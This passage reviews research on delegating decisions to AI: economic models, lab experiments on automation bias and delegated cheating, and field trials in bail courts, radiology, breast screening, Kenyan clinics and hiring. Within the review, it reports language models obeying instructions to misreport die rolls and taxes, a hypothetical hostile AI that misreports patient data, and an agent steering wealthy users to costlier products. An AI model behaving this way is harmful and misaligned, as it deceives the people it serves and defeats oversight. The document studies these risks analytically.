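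An AI system can have more influence if it also draws up the list of options. Suppose it offers the officer a choice between recovering the $100 at once and recovering it over ten weeks. She may study both carefully and choose freely, but the system has already ruled out a waiver by not listing it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a 2026 framework for research teams, makes the same point about whoever selects the hypotheses and evidence that others see. The officer's effort restores her control only if she spends some of it looking for options the system left out.

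Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that some of this authority belongs to the company that supplied the model. He uses the term "stacked delegation" for cases where an organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. To measure those limits, he gave language models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that favoured profit or efficiency, and then added pressure, such as a warning of imminent bankruptcy.

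An open model from Meta dropped the cautious option in 20 of 30 combinations of dilemma and pressure before it was trained to fit Meta's values, and in 5 of 57 afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, did so in 1 of 60. When Park asked the Meta model to rank the groups affected by a decision, it put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time before the training and 28 per cent afterwards.

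A model that holds firmly to its recommendation may still be giving good advice. In one dilemma, contamination at a food factory is legal but rising, and many managers would want an adviser that firmly recommends stopping production. But the organisation did not choose how firm its adviser would be, and Park's results suggest that rewording the question may not change the answer.

### Three assumptions

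Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows how reliable the AI system is. Gans's bridge shows one way this assumption can fail, since the system's average reliability can be public while nobody knows in which cases it is less reliable. People may also wrongly expect an AI system to choose as they or other humans would, and *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) explains how this can lead them to delegate the wrong decisions.

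A principal that doesn't know whether to trust a system can limit how much the system can affect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives the example of a risky treatment that helps 40 per cent of patients and harms the rest. A hospital gives an AI system one more fact about each patient, which splits them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how this fact relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the system reports this. In the worst case, the smaller group still contains exactly those patients, but the system reports that nobody in it needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the false report matches the overall rate in the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the larger group, and every patient in it is harmed.

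Fudenberg and Liang propose giving the system only facts that pick out small groups. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the fact singles out 1 per cent of patients, a hostile system can cause at most 1 per cent to be treated wrongly, but a helpful one can also do only a little good. Their worst case is extreme, because it assumes a fully informed system with goals opposite to the hospital's. Still, capping the share of cases the system can affect is a safeguard that doesn't depend on an officer's alertness.

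The model also assumes that the AI system is aligned with the department's preferences, so that it proposes the department's favourite option whenever it finds it. Athey and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, which can change who should decide. Suppose that one in five of the system's finds is an option worth only half of B to the department, though the officer likes it as much as she likes the department's favourite. At E = 0.95, letting the system decide then yields 85.7 instead of 95.2. Letting the officer decide yields 87.9, so authority should return to her, but having no system at all would be better still.

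Software can fail to serve its principal's aims even if it has no aims of its own. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, trace such failures to unintended bias and to designers who favour commercial interests over users' interests. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a possible example, in which a personal AI agent recommends more expensive products to users it infers are rich, even when they ask it not to. Dowding and Taylor note that a principal can inspect a program in a way they can't inspect an employee's mind, but this helps little when the program is too complex to understand. Checking every output isn't a solution either, because the principal might as well do the task themselves.

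Delegation may not require perfect agreement, though. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare an AI system to a financial adviser whose skill is worth fees the client would rather not pay. They prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if learning what the system believes and wants would lead her to adopt its preferences. For a particular kind of decision, she can accept less agreement in exchange for greater accuracy. This favours delegating one type of case at a time over granting general authority.

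The remaining assumption is that the department makes a single decision. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an AI system with more options than a person will also face different problems, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, so a comparison based on current cases may not hold for future ones. A department that decides repeatedly can also learn, and *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations keep adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about it comes in.

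However, that evidence depends on officers continuing to look into cases. In the example, an officer facing a system with E = 0.95 and final authority looks into only 5 per cent of cases, so the office would have little to compare the system's choices with. Gans identifies the opposite problem. Users learn about a system only from the tasks they give it, so they may never find out that it has improved at the tasks they stopped giving it. An office that learned not to give its software claims involving a hospital stay could go on withholding them long after the software had become good at them.

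## Laboratory experiments on people who delegate to AI or oversee it

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer to every case and can plant wrong advice. Experimenters have used this control to study what people ask a machine to do for them and how well they check its recommendations.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. In the first experiment, 597 American adults watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents, by reporting ten sixes.

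Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a program report for them, and the experimenters varied how they instructed it.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | about 50% |
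| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of the kind of program offered, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues had expected people to cheat more when they gave the program examples or goals. Lying is unpleasant partly because people don't like to see themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out how, without spelling out the lie as they would by writing a rule that turns a one into a six. The researchers had not expected the drop from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote rules, since writing a rule is about as explicit as lying in person.

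The 15 per cent figure depends on counting only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, as honest. A participant who picked the middle as a reasonable compromise counted as a partial cheat, but may not have thought of it as cheating. The result held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, although participants may still have been choosing the middle as a compromise.

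These programs were simple and contained no language model, so better AI hasn't made the results out of date. The results are relevant to any institution that gives software a target. A manager who tells an AI agent to recover as much overpaid benefit as possible sets a goal and may never have to tell it to treat doubtful payslips as proof of debt. Unlike the participants, she doesn't keep the money, but a performance rating based on the amount recovered would give her a similar motive.

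### How human and AI delegates responded

Language models can take the same written instructions as a person, so Köbis and colleagues compared the two as delegates. They asked 390 people to write instructions for the die task, once for a human delegate and once for an AI system. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the AI system than from the human.

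The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people, who earned money for following them, and to four language models. Nearly all the delegates obeyed requests for honesty. When the instructions asked for full cheating, meaning a reported six every time, three of the models complied in 98 per cent of cases and the fourth in 79 per cent. About half of the human delegates refused, even though refusing cost them money.

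The researchers repeated the comparison with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. This time, participants did ask AI systems to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted AI systems to declare 83 per cent of the income and human delegates to declare 85 per cent. When told to declare nothing, the AI delegates obeyed 61 per cent of the time and the human delegates 26 per cent.

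However, human and AI delegates declared the full income equally often, in 35 per cent of these cases. They differed in how often they compromised, with about 39 per cent of human delegates declaring part of the income, compared with only 4 per cent of AI delegates. So an official who receives an improper order may soften it without openly refusing, and an institution could lose this informal check when software takes over the job.

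The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. In the die task, GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly reported rolls honestly after any warning. The three newer models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) mostly went on cheating unless the user's own message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was not enough. Companies have since replaced all four models, so these rates don't describe the AI agents that governments were buying in late 2026. But warnings worked less well on the newer models than on GPT-4, so it would be unwise to assume that each generation is more likely to refuse to cheat.

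People can also delegate dishonesty without giving instructions, by choosing a delegate that has been dishonest before. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw how delegates had reported past die rolls and preferred the dishonest ones. They were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated about 41 per cent of their decisions to a language model when the people affected couldn't tell, yet payoffs did not fall. The 41 per cent figure also suggests that staff might delegate many decisions without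 telling anyone.

### Whether a person and an AI system do better together

The usual argument for keeping a human in the loop is that a person and an AI system will catch each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

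Combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or rejecting a notice. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did 0.19 better than the better of the two alone, but that estimate rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

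The result depended heavily on who was better at the task alone. Adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when the people were better, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, while together they reached 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the software. The person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems they analysed.

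Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the numbers and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without the most unusual ones. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested were probably well behind those in use by October 2026.

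The comparison is also demanding because the researchers could see whether the people or the software had done better, while an office has to choose between them beforehand. Choosing the better performer afterwards slightly biases the comparison against the combination, because luck partly determines which does better. Still, the results give an office little reason to expect better decisions from adding a human approver to a system that already outperforms its staff. The office may have other reasons to keep the approver, including legal duties of human oversight.

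Dividing the work between the person and the AI system is more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the benefits office, the software could match wages to dates while the officer decided questions of judgement. This evidence is only a correlation across experiments that also differed in other ways, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts in advance.

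### Accepting wrong advice, and accepting it selectively

To test whether people trust the software too much or too little, experimenters give participants advice that the participants could recognize as wrong. An average loss doesn't show which of the two errors people made.

In an experiment by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on decisions about public employees, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and the researchers concluded that there was no sign of automation bias. But this only compares trust in algorithms with trust in experts, so people could check both too little and still show no difference.

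In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's next experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again regardless of whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. They call this selective adherence. Human review could therefore make an even-handed system discriminatory if officers correct its mistakes about some groups but not others. An approval rate for the whole office would not reveal this. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more cautious.

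The armed forces are particularly interested in automation bias because their staff may have only seconds to check advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A random half of the recommendations were wrong.

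In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, members of the public switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 18 per cent of the time and cadets 8 per cent. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the AI was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing, but this information hardly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference.

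Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. That is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The estimates of 18 and 8 per cent adjust for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many more people had used AI.

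The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that undue distrust was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. For the public, it is based on 1,592 trials, which is about the number of easier rounds that came with any AI advice, including advice that matched the participant's first answer. If those are the trials they used, a participant who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as having rejected the advice.

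### Why accepting advice can be rational

The models of Gans and of Huang and colleagues already gave unbiased staff a reason to check too little. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a study first posted in 2025, work out how much less accurate than an officer the software can be before it pays her to reject its advice. Suppose that:

- γ (gamma) is her reward for a correct decision and β (beta) her penalty for a wrong one.
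- λ (lambda) is what it costs her in effort to work out the answer herself.
- P_AI is the probability that the AI system is right, and P_H the probability that she would be right on her own.

If she accepts the advice, she can expect P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β. If she works the case out herself, she can expect P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. She therefore does at least as well by accepting whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

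With a reward of 6, a penalty of 4 and an effort cost of 1, the last term is 0.1, so an officer who would be right 85 per cent of the time should accept advice from any system that is right at least 75 per cent of the time. This 10-point gap narrows when she has more at stake and widens when checking is harder. Her employer may not want to close it completely, because it also pays for her time.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for correct answers that people work out themselves. A bonus of λ/P_H cancels the effect of effort, and in this example it would be about 1.18. They tested the bonus on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify what was in 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. The AI was an image classifier of an old design, but a better one would not have changed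 the test much, because the researchers chose photographs for which the AI and unaided people were each right about half the time.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved independently | 3p, plus 6p if solved independently when the AI's confidence was low |
| AI answers accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
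| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer AI answers outright, but accuracy hardly changed. The targeted bonus seemed to help most with photographs that are easier for people than for the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. The paper reports these gains in accuracy as statistically significant, but its tests appear to overstate the certainty. With 60 people in each group, the small overall gain would normally produce a test statistic of about 0.5, but the paper reports 5. The usual threshold for significance is about 2, which the larger gain would also fail to reach, though the drop in acceptance would easily exceed it.

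Some participants also took the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to solve the problem themselves and then entering the AI's answer. A few said they did this for the money. Under the flat bonus, 45 per cent of independent answers matched the AI's, compared with 17 per cent without a bonus. Not all of these matches were cheating, since someone who works out the right answer will also match the AI whenever it is right.

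The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because it made the task more mentally demanding. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the flat one. A department with a long backlog might reasonably prefer the flat bonus, or none. The experiment supports the claim that incentives affect how readily people defer to software, but it is much weaker evidence that paying them to defer less improves decisions.

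### From short tasks to office work

The advice in these experiments was wrong much more often than an institution would tolerate. If a benefits system made a mistake in one file in 50, an officer might approve correct notices all morning before seeing an incorrect one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Athey and colleagues similarly predict that effort falls as AI improves. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how often people miss a good system's rare errors.

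The stakes were also very small. Participants could gain 25 cents by lying about dice or £1.80 by identifying photographs, and the cadets earned a little course credit for taking part. Nobody could lose a job or wrongly put a claimant in debt. Larger stakes might make officers more careful, but they could also strengthen the fear of blame that the NSW Ombudsman described, and so make officers defer more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies which found that time pressure may increase overreliance and that having to answer to others reduces automation bias. An office can change both conditions by setting caseloads and deciding who must explain a mistake.

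The experiments also lasted only minutes, and their rules stayed fixed. In a real office, months of good recommendations might persuade managers to cut staff, leaving the remaining officers less time for each file. Officers who seldom work out a case themselves might gradually lose the ability to do so. An experiment on individuals can't detect these changes, because the experimenter decides how much time participants have and nobody takes part for long enough to get out of practice.

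Nearly all of these tasks also had a right answer, such as the number shown on a die, whereas waiving a debt is a matter of discretion. An experimenter who scores only accuracy can't say whether an officer should have overridden the software in such a case. Researchers who study judges' overrides of risk scores have a similar difficulty.

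## Field studies in courts, hospitals and hiring

Bail is one of the few official decisions with a fairly clear test of success. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Some courts let the judge consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss a court date or be arrested again, and researchers can look up whether either happened after a release. This made bail a natural place to study how officials use advice from software in their ordinary work.

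### Bail decisions and their missing outcomes

The records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, because someone in jail can't skip court or commit a new offence outside. Suppose an algorithm would have released 100 people whom judges jailed. Comparing them with similar people whom judges released won't settle whether releasing them would have been wise, because the judges may have noticed something about the 100, such as a threat to a witness, that isn't in the data.

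*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) partly gets around the problem that no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The study started with the people lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were on record. An algorithm then picked the riskiest of them to jail, until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's. The algorithm chose better than the strict judges did. One simulation suggested that it could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. Judges also seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative.

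That study compared judges with software, so it couldn't show what happens when a judge sees a prediction and may override it, as is normal in courts that use these tools. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied this arrangement in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The software scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining those who scored 6, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations. They released 54 per cent of the people it would have detained, and detained 12 per cent of those it would have released.

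A judge who overrides the algorithm to release a defendant may accept more risk than whoever set the cut-off, so the override isn't necessarily a mistake, even if the defendant later gets into trouble. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. If the defendants she released behaved worse than that, she was worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release, regardless of how lenient she was.

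This comparison again needs outcomes for people who stayed in jail, which the researchers estimated by extrapolation. Suppose that one judge released 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants, of whom 14 per cent got into trouble, and another released 90 per cent, of whom 16 per cent did. Extending that trend suggests that 18 per cent would get into trouble if a judge released every low-scoring defendant, including those whom real judges detained.

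By this measure, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. These shares depend heavily on the extrapolation. Under the best and worst possible assumptions about detained defendants instead, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent. But many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so little extrapolation was needed for them.

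The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. When surveyed, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify its best judges and let only them override the software.

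Judges in this city generally decided from the written risk report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. They were in much the same position as the benefits officer with 200 files a day. The results are weaker evidence about officials who have time to question the person in front of them.

### Why judges follow or ignore a score

Judges can have reasons besides accuracy to follow advice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences judges face for their decisions. A judge who releases someone on the software's advice might expect less blame if the release goes badly. The NSW Ombudsman suggested something similar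 about officials.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny made judges more cautious, but there was little sign that it helped them use the score better.

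Sentencing is harder to evaluate than bail because judges may legitimately pursue several aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined Virginia's adoption of risk scores for felony sentencing. The scores changed who went to prison, and they lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The 2019 version of the paper also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

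Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Many judges consider a young person less to blame for the same crime. This leniency would count as an error in an evaluation that measures only reoffending, although it may be a deliberate use of discretion. Virginia's experience is therefore not evidence that judges misunderstood the scores, but it shows that an accurate prediction may achieve little when the people who receive it have other aims.

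The most direct way to isolate a score's effect is to withhold it at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes a trial that did this in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk from a defendant's criminal history and age but not race or gender. Court staff numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the score. Seeing the score made little overall difference to judges' decisions.

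*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) tested whether the score improved judges' choices between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets a defendant go without paying. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, and that the same unknown number in each would behave well on a signature bond. If 650 people in one group received such a bond and behaved well, but only 630 in the other did, the judge must have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on 20 more people in the second group, whatever the unknown number is. By this method, the paper found that the score didn't make judges' decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

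This seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study, in which most judges would have done better to follow the software. The two studies used different scores and courts, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge did. The Dane County team tested the recommendations as they stood, so a badly placed cut-off would worsen the software's results even if it ranked defendants well. A court that wants to automate these decisions needs both an accurate ranking and a well-placed cut-off.

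Judges may also behave differently because they are in a trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with various biases in how they respond to a score, and the estimated effect changed with the simulated judges' behaviour. Another difficulty is knowing what else the judge saw, which a later trial in four Utah counties addresses. According to *Triage Score* (2026), Utah judges make the first release decision from paper files alone, and the researchers obtained those files.

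### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI system's probabilities of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the study falls between a laboratory experiment and a field trial. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers scored answers against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

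The AI system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy didn't improve. The predictions improved accuracy when they gave a disease a low probability, and reduced it when they gave an intermediate one. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI system lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

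Agarwal and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a formula for how people update their beliefs:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before)

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disease, or odds of one to four. The AI then gives a result that is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If this result is new evidence, her estimate should rise to even odds, or 50 per cent, which is what the formula gives when b and d are both 1. With the researchers' estimates of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, it would rise only to about 30 per cent. The researchers call this underweighting "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

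But the AI's evidence may not be new, since it comes from the same X-ray. If the AI only detected a shadow that she had already taken into account, she should stay at 20 per cent rather than move to 30. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own. They could therefore give the software too little weight overall and still let it mislead them in particular cases. Telling them to trust it more, or less, would not fix both errors.

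The researchers then calculated who should handle each case. The best arrangement gave some cases to the AI alone and most of the rest to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction. Few cases went to a radiologist with AI help, and that help also didn't save time. The AI system dates from 2019 and only classified images, and the researchers leave open whether the result applies to generative AI. With longer training, radiologists might also learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better.

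### Breast screening and primary care

The Swedish MASAI trial tested partial delegation by using software to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read. Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this standard method or to an AI-supported one. In the AI-supported group, software scored each scan's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

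The main test was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
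| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

ecancer describes this as a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers. The trial itself supports a weaker conclusion. Its margin of error runs from a rate 35 per cent lower to one 18 per cent higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they did. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

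The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so many of the additional ones found were probably tumours that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Earlier detection may save lives, but detecting harmless tumours leads to unnecessary treatment. Later screening rounds should help show how many of the additional tumours were harmless.

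A hospital elsewhere can't assume that it will get the same results from similar software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect care, the scans differed enough from earlier ones that they had to recalibrate its cut-off. In a programme like Sweden's, a badly set cut-off could leave many women without a second reader even though no radiologist had decided that they didn't need one.

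A trial in Kenya tested advice from a language model in ordinary clinics. The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record and checks the clinician's work at points such as diagnosis and treatment (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians at 16 facilities to use the record system with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

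The AI support tool improved clinicians' notes and decisions but didn't significantly change patients' outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI support and 2.0 per cent without it, ReachMD reports. There were only about 200 failures in total, too few to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may take a long time to show up in outcomes.

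### Job interviews run by AI

An employer can delegate the collection of information about applicants and still make the hiring decision itself. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to test AI voice agents that interview applicants. The firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned 67,056 of them to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

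Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start the job, and 17 per cent more likely to be in it after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. The 30-day figure counts all applicants, including those the firm never hired. It rose by about as much as the number who started, so each new employee was about as likely to stay for a month as before.

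More hires are useful to a recruitment firm, but they don't prove the firm chose better people. The results would look much the same whether AI interviews helped good applicants show their abilities or made average applicants look stronger. Thirty days is also too short to tell how well someone does a job.

According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the results. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the AI.

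Software that only gathers information can also change who gets hired. In an experiment in *Better Together* (2025), recruiters who saw reports from AI interviews chose candidates with weaker résumés but higher skill scores in those interviews. The recruiters kept formal authority over the decision, but much of what they knew about each candidate came from the software.

### Advice, partial delegation and full delegation

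Advice changed what judges, radiologists and clinicians decided more often than it improved the results. Trials in which software took over a whole step, such as sorting scans or conducting interviews, found clearer benefits, including less reading work and more hires. These studies differ in too many other ways to prove that handing over a step is better than giving advice. In MASAI, the software both sorted scans and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show which helped. But the pattern fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of a task. Sorting scans frees radiologists' time, whereas a second opinion on the same X-ray partly repeats what they already know.

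These studies' evidence on full delegation comes from calculating what would have happened if an institution had followed the software. None of them let software jail a defendant, clear a mammogram or hire an applicant by itself. In breast screening, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that researchers haven't produced the evidence to support replacing radiologists.

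Such calculations also rely on information that might no longer be available under full delegation. Angelova and colleagues could observe high-risk defendants on release only because judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain them. If the court had followed every recommendation, it would have had no outcomes for that group and no way to discover whether the score had become too harsh. The calculations also assume that people's effort stays the same, although in Athey and colleagues' model people put in less effort once the AI system has the final say.

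### Errors and people missing from the data

Fairness is hard to measure when the outcome itself may be biased. A new arrest depends partly on where police patrol, so a score can predict arrests well and still exaggerate the danger from people in heavily policed areas. Stevenson documented racial disparities in Virginia's risk score, according to a lecture abstract in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021). MASAI's researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity. The British mammography study found no systematic demographic disparities, but it tested the software without radiologists, who might follow its advice more readily for some patients than for others.

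Even large trials can miss rare errors. If the software caused a serious mistake for one woman in 10,000, MASAI would have contained about five cases, too few to distinguish from chance by comparing totals. A national programme screening a million women a year would produce 100 such mistakes annually.

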